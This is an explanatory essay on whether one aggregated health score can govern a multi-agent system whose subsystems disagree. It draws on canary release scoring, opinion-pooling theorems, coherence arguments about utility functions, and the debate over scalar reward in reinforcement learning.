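# Can a single health score govern a multi-agent system whose parts disagree?

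## What a global health score is and how subsystems can disagree

A global health score is a single number that represents the condition of a whole system. Engineers compute such scores for new versions of software, statisticians for countries, and developers now for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with some independence. The hard cases are systems whose parts each form their own judgement. Each such part is a subsystem, and it may be a sensor, a monitoring program, an agent or a committee member. A subsystem submits a report, which may be a probability, a yes or no, a ranking, or a rating of one quality. A profile is the full list of reports at one moment, one per subsystem. An aggregation rule is the function that turns a profile into a collective result. When that result is one number, and the system's permissions depend on it, the number is a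 global score.

Kayenta, a tool that Google and Netflix released in 2018, is a working example. Before a company gives a new version of its software to everyone, it sends a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%, to a trial copy (the "canary"), which Kayenta compares with a fresh copy of the old version. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that the tool tests each measurement separately, combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, and classifies the score as success, marginal or failure. The rollout continues after a success, is reversed after a failure, and can go to a human for approval after a marginal score.

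The score is a weighted average, the sum of each number times its weight, with weights that sum to one. *How canary judgment works*, from the documentation for Spinnaker, the release software that Kayenta plugs into, describes the default method. Measurements fall into groups, and each group's score is the percentage of its measurements that passed. The final score is the weighted average of the group scores, unless a measurement marked as critical fails badly, which sets the final score to 0. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting thresholds of 95 for a pass and 75 for a marginal result. Two groups of equal weight produce a final score of 75 whether one scores 100 and the other 50 or both score 75.

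A score governs a system when someone has decided in advance which action follows each value, and the system takes that action without anyone reading the reports. If a manager checks the score and then reads the reports to decide what to do, she is governing the system, with the score as one of her sources. By this standard, Kayenta's score governs at the two ends of its range, but a person can make the decision when the score falls in the middle.

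*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a model policy from Google, ties a number to an action even more tightly. A service with a target of 99.9% may fail on 0.1% of requests, or 1,000 in a million. If the service exceeds that budget over four weeks, the team halts all releases except those for top-priority issues and security fixes. Disputes about the calculation or the resulting action go to the chief technology officer. Pooling the judgements of several subsystems into one score requires deciding how much each counts, but this policy avoids that decision because its number measures only reliability.

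Speed is the most obvious reason to want such a number. Kaul and Phillips describe teams that would otherwise compare hundreds of measurements by hand, several times a day. They quote an engineer at Waze with more than 1,000 release pipelines, who says any human step "can be a huge blocker". They add that people misread graphs and mistake noise for real problems. That is plausible, but they are announcing a product and give no figures on how often the automatic score is right.

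Other reasons for using a single score come from outside software. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD published with the European Commission's research centre, covers indices that rank countries. Among the advantages it lists are that one index is easier to interpret than many separate indicators, shows progress over time, and promotes accountability. A team with forty indicators can usually find a few that look good, but a team that misses a single published number has to explain why. The handbook also warns that an index may hide serious failings in some dimensions if people can't see how it was built. It treats such indices as a way to start a discussion, whereas a system acts on a governing score before any discussion takes place.

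### One average, two profiles

Suppose that four subsystems examine a software release: a tester, a planner, a data checker and a security monitor. Each states the probability that the release is safe. A probability is a number from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly), and here it expresses how confident the subsystem is. Two releases produce these two profiles:

| Subsystem | Profile A | Profile B |
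|---|---|---|
| Tester | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Planner | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Data checker | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Security monitor | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) counts any difference in confidence as disagreement, though it grants that this stretches the word a little. This broad definition is useful here because the size of the difference matters, and odds make the size easier to see. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. The tester's 0.95 is 19 to 1 in favour of safety, and the security monitor's 0.20 is 4 to 1 against.

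Unequal weights do not remove the problem, because whatever the weights, any set of differing reports has the same weighted average as some set of identical reports. If the company gives the security monitor a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, Profile A drops to 0.64 and Profile B stays at 0.75. But four reports of 0.64 would give the same score as Profile A.

Whether the system should do the same thing in both cases depends on the losses from being wrong. The expected loss of an action is the loss from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Suppose releasing an unsafe version causes a loss of 20 units and holding back a safe one causes a loss of 10. If the probability of safety really is 0.75, releasing has an expected loss of 0.25 × 20 = 5 and holding back has an expected loss of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so the system should release the version.

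The right decision for Profile A depends on why the security monitor reports 0.20. It may have found a vulnerability in a component that the other three monitors did not check. In that case, 0.20 may be much closer to the truth than the average of 0.75, and at 0.20 releasing has an expected loss of 16, compared with 2 for holding back. If the security monitor is broken instead, the other three average about 0.93. The expected loss of releasing then falls to about 1.3, and the case for release is stronger than it would be at 0.75.

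Profile B may be more comfortable, but agreement among subsystems doesn't guarantee that their conclusions are correct. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (2026), a paper on everyday objects that act as agents, discusses a case in which five objects each observed a real pattern but together drew a false conclusion because they mistook a correlation for a cause. A check on how well they agreed would not have detected the error.

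### Four kinds of disagreement

Subsystems may hold different evidence about the same fact, as when a security monitor has opened a component that no other subsystem looked at. Much the same is true of two subsystems that saw the same evidence but brought different skill, time or background knowledge to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists all of these differences among the things that make one party more likely to be right. In its example, two students often get different answers to a mathematics problem. When they have disagreed, each has been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong the other 20%, so neither has a reason to prefer their own answer. The remedy for this kind of disagreement is to combine what the subsystems know. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that the proper rule for doing so depends on whether the subsystems' opinions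 rest on shared or private information.

The subsystems may also be rating different qualities. If the tester takes "safe" to mean that the program will not crash, and the security monitor takes it to mean that no attacker can get in, then 0.95 and 0.20 can both be excellent estimates. They seem to conflict only because they share a scale. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, traces conflict between sources either to unreliable sources or to sources that do not describe the same observation, and holds that the latter should not be combined. That rule applies to evidence about a fact. A company may still want an index of overall quality, but it then has to decide how far stability can make up for weak security, which evidence about this release cannot settle.

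Subsystems can also disagree because they have different goals. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) studies three AI agents with roles in running a clinic. The intake agent is assigned to focus on timely access for patients, the provider agent on work that runs past the end of a session, and the scheduler on unused gaps between appointments. The researchers measure disagreement by the spread in the weights the agents give to these criteria. All three agents could accept the same forecast for every possible timetable and still want different timetables. The system's owner can set the weights when subsystems merely rate different qualities, but these agents disagree about the weights themselves, so the remedy is a vote, a bargain or a ruling by someone with authority. The theory of collective choice treats these problems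 separately, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* has different sections for combining preferences, ratings and judgements.

Finally, a report may be faulty or dishonest. A sensor sticks at one value, an agent invents a fact, or an attacker takes over a monitor. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* separates checking whether a member should belong to the group from checking whether a given report is accurate. The designer then repairs the subsystem, gives it less weight or excludes it. These responses are wrong for an honest subsystem with better evidence, which is easy to mistake for a faulty or dishonest one. When no track record is available, Martin proposes estimating a source's reliability from its conflict with the others, so that the source that disagrees most counts least. In Profile A, that would reduce the security monitor's influence whether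 it is broken or is the only subsystem to have found the hole.

Any of these causes could produce a figure of 0.20, so the score's designer has to look for the cause outside the profile, in logs, track records, or the exact question each subsystem received.

### The same problem among AI agents

*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, argues that developers of multi-agent systems check each agent by itself and neglect the whole. It calls for a shift from aligning single agents (each one does what people intend) to agreement across the system, where agents interpret one another consistently and reach coherent decisions together. It reviews ten kinds of application, including software development and financial trading, and finds no safeguards against attack in any of them. The conflicts it lists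 are largely the same as the four kinds above. For instance, two vehicles may interpret the alert "slow down due to road conditions" differently. The paper adds that developers have no unified framework for combining measurements of single agents into an assessment of the system, and warns that hidden conflicts often lead to overconfident decisions.

Agreement is a risky target for a score, though, because agents in a discussion tend to drift towards the group's view even when some of them started with the right answer. Hu and colleagues cite this problem themselves. A score that rewarded agreement would rate four agents that had copied one another above four that had not. The paper treats conflict as a permanent feature of these systems, something to manage rather than remove. It proposes ways to manage conflict but does not test a score.

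The rule for combining judgments can change the outcome, as a small trial shows. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes six AI modules judging six designs for a protocol that lets computers agree on a result even when some of them fail or send false information. The modules used different criteria, such as sound proofs, efficiency or simplicity. All six designs passed when the modules' scores were averaged and an average of 0.6 was enough to pass, but none passed when any single module could veto. A third rule, which made some objections binding without giving every module a veto, accepted two designs, and three after a revision.

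The paper criticizes averaging because it "collapses structured disagreement", but its trial does not show that the average chose badly. The trial ran each rule once and counted acceptances without measuring how many were correct. It also assumed from the start that all six designs met the hard requirements, so perhaps all six deserved to pass.

Existing tools for evaluating AI agents combine scores in different ways. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) describes a tool in which several jurors score an agent from 0 to 10 on each quality. By default, the tool takes the median as the score for that quality and reports the gap between the highest and lowest scores as a separate confidence figure. The tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) takes a weighted average, then caps it at the lowest score on any critical quality. Neither rule was designed for probabilities of safety, but we can apply the same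 arithmetic to them. Profile B scores 0.75 under both rules. Profile A scores 0.925 under the median rule, which makes it the healthier release, but 0.20 under the cap if security counts as critical.

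## Testing whether one number is enough for the decision

Whether a score leaves out too much depends on what the system can do with it, so the designer should first list the possible actions, such as releasing a version or holding it back. The designer should then look for two profiles that have the same score but call for different actions. If such a pair exists, the score omits information the decision needs. Otherwise the score is sufficient, and the system loses nothing by acting on it alone. A score that is sufficient for one list of actions may not be sufficient for a longer one.

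### Two actions and a threshold

Suppose the company can only release the version or halt it. Let p be the probability that the version is safe, L the loss from releasing an unsafe version, and H the loss from halting a safe one. Releasing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, and halting has an expected loss of p × H. Releasing is better when

(1 − p) × L < p × H, which rearranges to p > L / (L + H).

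The losses of 20 and 10 in the earlier calculation put the threshold at two thirds, so 0.75 was high enough for release. If L is 4 and H is 1, the threshold rises to 0.8 and 0.75 is too low. At 0.75, releasing has an expected loss of 1 and halting has an expected loss of 0.75.

With two actions and fixed losses, one number is enough if it is the probability of safety given everything in the profile. Once the company has that probability, the subsystems' disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The average of the reports may be a different number, though. Profile A's average is consistent with a true probability near 0.20 or near 0.93, which are on opposite sides of 0.8, so the average isn't enough even with two actions.

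People can also use the formula to check thresholds they set by intuition. Spinnaker's suggested pass mark of 95 would make sense if an unsafe release were 19 times as bad as a needless halt, because 19/(19 + 1) is 0.95. But Kayenta's score isn't a probability, so someone would first have to find out how often versions that score 95 turn out to be safe.

### Adding a third action

Now suppose the company can also investigate before it decides, which adds 0.2 to its loss. To keep the comparison fair, assume that 0.75 is the correct probability of safety for both profiles. For Profile A, assume that investigating the security monitor's dissent reveals the truth. The company then takes the right action and loses only 0.2. For Profile B, assume that nobody holds any further evidence. The company learns nothing from investigating and halts anyway, for an expected loss of 0.95.

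| Action | Expected loss, Profile A | Expected loss, Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halt | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Investigate | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Profile A warrants an investigation and Profile B warrants a halt, even though both have the same score. We assume that score is correct, so a better estimate of p would not help in choosing between the two actions.

These assumptions are illustrative and could easily be reversed. The four subsystems in Profile B might all report 0.75 because nobody has run an obvious test, while the security monitor in Profile A might have nothing to add to its report. The choice between investigating and halting therefore depends on the chance, q, that an investigation would settle the question. If q is the same whether or not the version is safe, the expected loss of investigating is 0.2 + (1 − q) × 0.75. When q is above about 27%, this is lower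 than the loss from halting. The decision therefore depends on both p and q, much as statisticians separate uncertainty that more evidence could remove from uncertainty that would remain.

A score that fails the test may still be worth using. Suppose half the releases that score 0.75 resemble Profile A and half resemble Profile B. A system that has only the score must treat them all alike, and its best policy is to investigate every one, for an average loss of 0.575. A system that could tell them apart would have an average loss of 0.475, which is 0.1 lower per release. If having someone read the reports costs more than that, the company should keep using the score alone.

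A designer can also pass the test trivially by defining a score that equals 0 for halt, 1 for investigate and 2 for release. This score is sufficient by construction, but it records a decision rather than measuring the system's health. Someone has to work out the right action from the full profile before assigning the number, and has to do it again whenever the losses change.

Developers of language models face a related problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. In a method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt. The method computes a weighted total of each answer's rewards and compares it with the group's average and spread. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that the resulting training signal depends only on the weighted total, not on how the individual rewards add up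 to it. The comparison can also hide differences in the total. *GDPO* (2026) points out that a pair of answers that earn 0 and 2 produces the same signals as a pair that earn 0 and 1, because each answer in both pairs is one standard deviation from the average.

Both papers propose rescaling each reward separately before adding them. Each answer still gets one number, but that number preserves more distinctions between answers. Those distinctions are useful only if the model should learn something different from the answers they separate, so a higher count of distinct signals doesn't by itself show that training has improved.

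### The argument that rational agents need one number

A system that has to act needs some way to rank its options, and according to a well-known argument, the ranking has to come from a single number. AI Impacts, a research group, reconstructs the argument without endorsing it. Whatever you care about, the argument goes, you do best by giving each thing a consistent numerical value and maximizing the expected sum. These values form a utility function. The usual reason is that an agent without one can be exploited. Suppose a company has version 1 of a product, prefers version 2 to version 1, version 3 to version 2, and version 1 to version 3, and will pay a small fee for each switch it prefers. A supplier who offers the switches in order can bring the company back to version 1 after collecting three fees.

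Arguments of this kind are called coherence arguments, and they usually rely on a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. An agent's preferences between gambles match those of an expected utility maximizer if and only if they satisfy four conditions. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires it to prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. Independence requires that mixing the same third gamble into both options leaves the preference between them unchanged. Continuity requires that, for any three gambles in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good as the middle one.

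Even if the argument is right, it doesn't support governing by a health score. Expected utility assigns a number to each action, and the agent calculates that number from all its evidence. The table above gives these numbers for three actions, which ranks them completely in both profiles. A coherent company would investigate in Profile A and halt in Profile B, but it couldn't tell the profiles apart from the health score alone, because the score is 0.75 in both. The argument supports a single standard for comparing actions, which a company can have without a single measure of the system's condition.

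That leaves the harder case, in which the subsystems have different goals and share no standard for comparing actions.

### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) argues that a system can avoid exploitation without a shared standard. Wentworth imagines a committee that changes its pizza order only by unanimous agreement. One member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushrooms, so they keep whichever topping they already have. The committee's preferences are incomplete, so no utility function describes them. But nobody can get it to pay for a series of changes that ends where it began, because it refuses any change that makes a member worse off. Wentworth also claims the converse, that some committee of this kind could produce any set of preferences that has no cycles and covers a finite number of options. His real-world example is a financial market, which is very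 hard to exploit even though economists find that it has no utility function in general. The trades a market will make depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on the market's past.

In a release system, this committee would keep the current version until every subsystem preferred the new one. The result would then depend heavily on which version came first. The company may want this if the current version is known to work, but it is dangerous if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in that version and one subsystem objects to the fix.

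Wentworth later retracted the claim that there is nothing wrong with such preferences, and he credits the objection to a colleague. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) develops the objection with another pizza example. John's utilities for mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni are 2, 1 and 3, and David's are 1, 3 and 2. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can miss a route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni that would leave both better off.

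In the proposed contract, each man gives up the veto that blocks the other. The swap to anchovy leaves John worse off by 1 and David better off by 2, while the swap to pepperoni leaves David worse off by 1 and John better off by 2. If the two swaps happen equally often, both men gain. If one kind of offer is more common, the contract can use random numbers to decide which vetoes lapse, with odds that keep anchovy as frequent as before and replace some of the mushroom with pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a contract is available whenever a group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Members would have a reason to keep signing contracts until the group behaved as if it had one utility function.

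They acknowledge the argument's weak points. The members have to look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and bargaining may break down. The argument also assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely to come. This is a serious limitation here, because subsystems that disagree about probabilities may not find a contract that all of them expect to gain from.

### What the coherence theorems prove

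A few months before that retraction, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems that people cite for the claim that an agent without a utility function will pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he reported finding no theorem that proves the claim. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and the complete class theorem, which does involve them, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

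Thornley's case depends on distinguishing indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose after a dollar is added to the egg. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, and the claim that a rational agent can't have them needs an argument.

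The usual argument uses another sequence of trades. Suppose a company can't rank version B, which is slower but more secure, against either version A or A−, which is A with a known bug. It might switch from A to B and then from B to A−, ending up with a version it likes less than the one it started with. Thornley replies that the company can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. This policy never requires the company to act against its preferences, provided that it knows what offers are coming and can plan for them. But the policy requires a record of past choices, which a score computed from the current profile doesn't contain.

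In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argued that the pizza committee's trouble came from its veto rule. He proposed a rule that compares whole sequences of trades and rejects a sequence if another is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. John and David would then accept anchovy as a step toward pepperoni, but could still have no preference between the two in other situations. Wentworth answered that even agents who plan ahead usually don't know which trades they will be offered.

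Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated plans under a rule of this type, including when chance events affect what happens next. He also proved that when the agent meets options it had not considered, its choices never fill in all the gaps in its preferences. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the rule fills them at the start, when the agent settles on a plan. Petersen thinks that picking a plan arbitrarily from several acceptable ones doesn't reveal a preference, just as a mule walking towards hay need not prefer hay to water.

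I think Thornley and Petersen have the stronger theoretical argument. A system without a single utility function can still avoid sure losses. But Wentworth and Lorell's example is a good objection to the simplest kind of committee, which decides whether to veto each change as it comes up. This is also the kind a company is most likely to build.

*The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of conditions leaves preferences that fit a set of expected utilities instead of a single utility function. In a simple version for the release example, two teams both put the loss from a needless halt at 1. The product team puts the loss from an unsafe release at 2, and the security team puts it at 9, so their thresholds are about 0.67 and 0.9. Above 0.9 both teams would release, below 0.67 both would halt, and between those figures the company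 has no agreed ranking.

If release and halt are the only actions, the company can still use the probability of safety to tell which of the three ranges a version falls in. It can act on the number alone in the top and bottom ranges and refer versions in the middle range to a person, as Kayenta does with marginal scores. Combining the teams' losses into one figure is a different problem. Harsanyi's theorem supports weighted sums of utilities for this, while Arrow's theorem limits what any rule can do with rankings alone.

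Even with incomplete preferences, the company can also have definite preferences between risky options. Suppose it can't rank a fast version against a secure one, and a coin toss has put one in each of two sealed packages. Someone then slightly improves whatever is in the second package. However the coin landed, the company still can't rank the contents. But the second package offers an even chance of an improved fast version or an improved secure one, which is better than an even chance of the originals. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the company must prefer the second package in cases like this.

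### The dispute over scalar reward

Reinforcement learning researchers have argued about the same issue in terms of scalar reward, meaning reward expressed as a single number. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is that goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of one such signal. "Reward is enough" (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the bolder claim that maximizing reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. "Scalar reward is not enough" (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts much of this but denies that the reward can be a single number.

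Silver and his co-authors wrote that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose three versions are rated for speed and security, and their ratings are 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. Whatever the weights, the third version averages 4 and one of the others averages at least 5, so the third never wins, even if it is the only one anybody would be willing to release. This is a good objection to weighted averages, but not to single numbers in general. If each version is scored by its lower rating, the result is still one number, and the third version scores highest.

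They also point to strict priorities, such as a rule that speed counts only between equally safe versions. No single number can represent such an ordering when both qualities vary continuously. It can when there are only a few levels, but the designer has to choose a formula that preserves the order. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to propose scientific ideas, uses nine yes-or-no items, five of them primary. Its reward counts only the primary items if an idea meets at least four of them, and counts all nine otherwise, to give more encouragement early in training. An idea that meets all five primary items therefore earns 5, while one that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7, which reverses the intended priority. Giving five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item would have kept the order.

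Vamplew and colleagues also object that relying on a single total causes problems after the designer has chosen the weights. An agent that has only seen a total can't easily adapt when priorities change, and it can only explain a bad decision by saying that the action had the highest reward. Separate objectives would show which trade-off went wrong. An agent that tracks them can also notice when it faces a trade-off it has never met. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that noticed this could ask a person or shut down safely. This is a reason to keep the profile available, though a designer could instead add a separate alarm for unfamiliar situations and leave the reward as it is.

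Silver and his co-authors treated problems with separate objectives as special cases and preferred to solve the general problem. Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. That is true, but it doesn't show how often a longer list makes a difference.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates a result that Abel and others published in 2021. For any finite environment, there is some way of dividing policies into good and bad that can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience. An example of my own shows how this can happen. An owner has two versions of a program and wants two servers to run different ones, so that one can take over if the other fails. If each server earns a reward for the version it runs and the rewards are added, the totals for the two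 mixed arrangements sum to the same figure as the totals for the two matched ones, so the mixed arrangements can't both score higher than both matched ones. A health score that adds up ratings of separate subsystems has the same limitation, unless the designer adds a rating for the pair.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which a reward of this kind can represent a goal. The preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth about time. The fifth requires that putting the same event in front of two histories scales the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on the event. Without it, a single reward still exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. So if the right action depends on a system's history, a score computed only from the current profile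 can fail where one that also uses the history would succeed.

Limits on total risk break the independence condition. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that many drives don't by themselves rule out a single reward, since a fixed formula can combine them. Its counterexample to a single reward is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a budget. The animal's best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage, with even odds, whereas maximizing a single expected reward never requires a random policy.

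A company might have a fast service that earns 10 with a 10% risk of failure, a slow one that earns 4 with no risk, and a rule that average risk may not exceed 5%. The best plan is to use each service half the time, which earns 7 on average. A score that subtracts a penalty for risk ranks the fast service highest when the penalty is low and the slow one highest when it is high. At the one penalty where the two services tie, every mixture of them ties too, so no penalty ranks the best plan above all the others. Google's error budget is also a limit on average risk, because it applies to four weeks of requests taken together.

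The two sides are closer in practice than the titles of the 2021 papers suggest. Separate rewards can become one number once the designer knows how a particular person or use combines them, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the main methods for handling several rewards still optimize a single number built from them. Researchers now keep the parts separate for longer. *LEMUR* (2026) warns that fitting one reward to people's comparisons can mix up different criteria, so it learns a separate reward for each stream of feedback and trains a set of policies on all of them.

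## Combining probabilities about the same event

The threshold rule uses the probability of safety given everything in the profile. No subsystem reports that probability, so the company has to calculate it from the four reports. Several standard rules for doing this give answers for Profile A that range from 0.20 to 0.999.

### Checks before pooling

Pooling only makes sense for probabilities of the same event, so the designer should first write down exactly which event each subsystem's probability refers to. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the tester gives a 0.95 probability that a version is safe from crashes, and the security monitor gives a 0.20 probability that it is safe from attacks. The average is 0.575, but the probability that the version is safe from both can't be higher than 0.20, and it is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 if the two are independent.

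The designer should then check calibration, meaning whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the tester gives 0.95 to a set of versions and only 80% of them prove safe, the company should read the tester's 0.95 as 0.80. This check needs a long record, because even with a perfectly calibrated tester, three or more of twenty versions given 0.95 would be unsafe about 8% of the time. The record also leaves out most of the versions that the company held back, since nobody finds out whether they would have been safe. And calibration alone doesn't make a subsystem useful. If 90% of versions are safe, a subsystem that always reports 0.90 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish safe versions from unsafe ones.

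The combined probability should also depend on how much evidence the subsystems share. Four subsystems that all report 0.75 produce the same profile whether they read one test log or each ran its own test. In the first case, the company has four readings of the same log. In the second, it has four separate pieces of evidence, which together may justify a figure well above or below 0.75.

### Five rules and one threshold

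Linear pooling is the weighted average from the earlier examples. With reports p₁ to pₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to 1, the pooled probability is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Geometric pooling multiplies instead of adding. It raises each report to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

G = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ.

Applying the same calculation to the probabilities that the version is unsafe, 1 − p₁ to 1 − pₙ, gives a second number, G′. The pooled probability that the version is safe is G / (G + G′), which makes the pooled probabilities of safe and unsafe sum to 1. The simplest form of multiplicative pooling uses the same formula with every exponent equal to 1.

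Both calculations are easier in odds. The odds in Profile A are 19, 19, 9 and 1/4. Their product is about 812, which corresponds to a probability of 0.999. With equal weights, the geometric pool is the fourth root of 812, or about 5.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. The table also shows the median and the minimum and applies a threshold of 0.8.

| Rule | Profile A | Decision | Profile B | Decision |
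|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 0.75 | Halt | 0.75 | Halt |
| Geometric, equal weights | 0.84 | Release | 0.75 | Halt |
| Multiplicative, simplest form | 0.999 | Release | 0.99 | Release |
| Median | 0.925 | Release | 0.75 | Halt |
| Minimum | 0.20 | Halt | 0.75 | Halt |

The company would release the version in Profile A under three of these rules and halt it under the other two. It would release the version in Profile B only under multiplicative pooling, which produces a figure higher than any of the four reports. The median for Profile A would be the same whether the security monitor reported 0.01 or 0.89. The minimum depends only on the lowest report, so adding a fifth subsystem could lower it but never raise it.

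### What averaging preserves

Researchers usually compare pooling rules by listing conditions, or axioms, that a good rule should meet and proving which rules meet them. One condition, eventwise independence, requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the reports about that event. Another, unanimity preservation, requires the pool to match the subsystems when they agree about everything. Dietrich and List explain in their review that linear rules, which average the reports, are the only ones that meet both conditions when there are more than two possible outcomes.

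With only two outcomes, safe and unsafe, the theorem doesn't apply, and geometric pooling and the median also meet both conditions. The difference from averaging appears once the company splits "unsafe" into "crashes" and "lets an attacker in". Suppose each of three subsystems gives 0.8 to a different outcome and 0.1 to each of the other two. One of the outcomes must happen, so the combined probabilities should add up to 1. Averages always do, but the median for each outcome is 0.1, so the medians add up to only 0.3.

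Geometric pools also add up to 1, but only because the rule rescales them, and the rescaling makes the result depend on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. Suppose two subsystems agree that the probability of safety is 0.75. One gives 0.24 to a crash and 0.01 to an attack, and the other gives 0.01 to a crash and 0.24 to an attack. If the designer pools only two outcomes, safe and unsafe, the probability of safety stays at 0.75. If the designer pools all three outcomes, it rises to 0.88, which is above the threshold, because the subsystems disagree about what would go wrong. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), a survey of the field, gives an example of the same effect with forecasts of heavy and light rain.

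Whoever draws up the list of outcomes could exploit this to get a release approved. Dietrich and List offer two practical arguments for eventwise independence: it prevents this kind of manipulation, and it is convenient because a committee can settle the probability of one event at a time.

The condition also prevents a company from giving the security monitor the most weight on attacks and the tester the most weight on crashes. Linear pooling requires the same weights for every event, because different weights can produce inconsistent probabilities. The company can have more freedom if it needs probabilities for only a few events and not for all their combinations. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, give the example of a panel that cares about a blizzard and an interest-rate increase but not about "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase". They prove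 that linear pooling is still the only option for a large class of such lists of events, but that many other lists allow non-linear rules.

Averaging can also make events dependent when every subsystem treats them as independent. Suppose a release has two safeguards, and two subsystems both treat the safeguards as independent. The first subsystem gives each safeguard a 0.9 chance of working, and the second gives each a 0.1 chance. Their probabilities that both safeguards work are 0.81 and 0.01, which average to 0.41. But the average for each safeguard is 0.5, and if the safeguards were independent, both would work with probability 0.25. A company that used 0.41 in one calculation and 0.25 in another could pay 0.41 for a bet that both safeguards work, sell the same bet for 0.25, and lose 0.16 whatever happened.

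Elkin and Pettigrew regard this as a serious failing, but I think it is less serious. If the company believes that one of the reporters is right but doesn't know which, the failure of the first safeguard is evidence that the pessimist is right, which should raise the company's probability that the second will fail too. The two events are then linked for the company, and 0.41 is the correct figure. Dietrich and List also doubt that a pool should preserve every judgement of independence, because some are accidental. Geometric pooling over the four combinations gives 0.25 in this example, but no geometric or multiplicative rule preserves independence in general unless one reporter gets all the weight.

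The stronger objection to averaging concerns accuracy. A company that hears from only one subsystem should adopt its figure if that subsystem is calibrated. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, discuss a 1995 theorem by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, which shows that if the company would adopt either of two reports when it hears only one, and their average when it hears both, it must be certain that the two reports never differ.

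The proof takes a few lines. Let S be 1 for a safe version and 0 for an unsafe one, let Q and R be the two reports, and let E stand for the average over many versions. Because Q is calibrated, E(SQ) = E(Q²). If (Q + R)/2 is the right probability given both reports, E(SQ) is also equal to E(Q(Q + R)/2), and so E(Q²) = E(QR). The same reasoning gives E(R²) = E(QR). It follows that

E((Q − R)²) = E(Q²) − 2E(QR) + E(R²) = 0,

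which is possible only if Q and R are always equal.

Suppose half of all versions are safe, and two subsystems run separate tests, each of which is right 80% of the time. Each subsystem reports a 0.8 probability of safety when its test passes and 0.2 when it fails, so both are calibrated. If their mistakes are unrelated, the odds of safety when both report 0.8 are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so about 94% of those versions are safe. The average is still 0.8, about 14 percentage points too low. According to Pettigrew and Weisberg, Zhang has extended the theorem to every rule whose result always lies strictly between two differing reports. With two outcomes, that includes geometric pooling. A company that has calibrated every subsystem therefore still has to calibrate the pooled score.

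Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds, because it represents the members of a group fairly, but not on epistemic grounds, because it doesn't make good use of what they know. Fair representation matters in a committee of people, but a company has no obvious reason to give its monitoring programs fair representation.

### Evidence that every subsystem has seen

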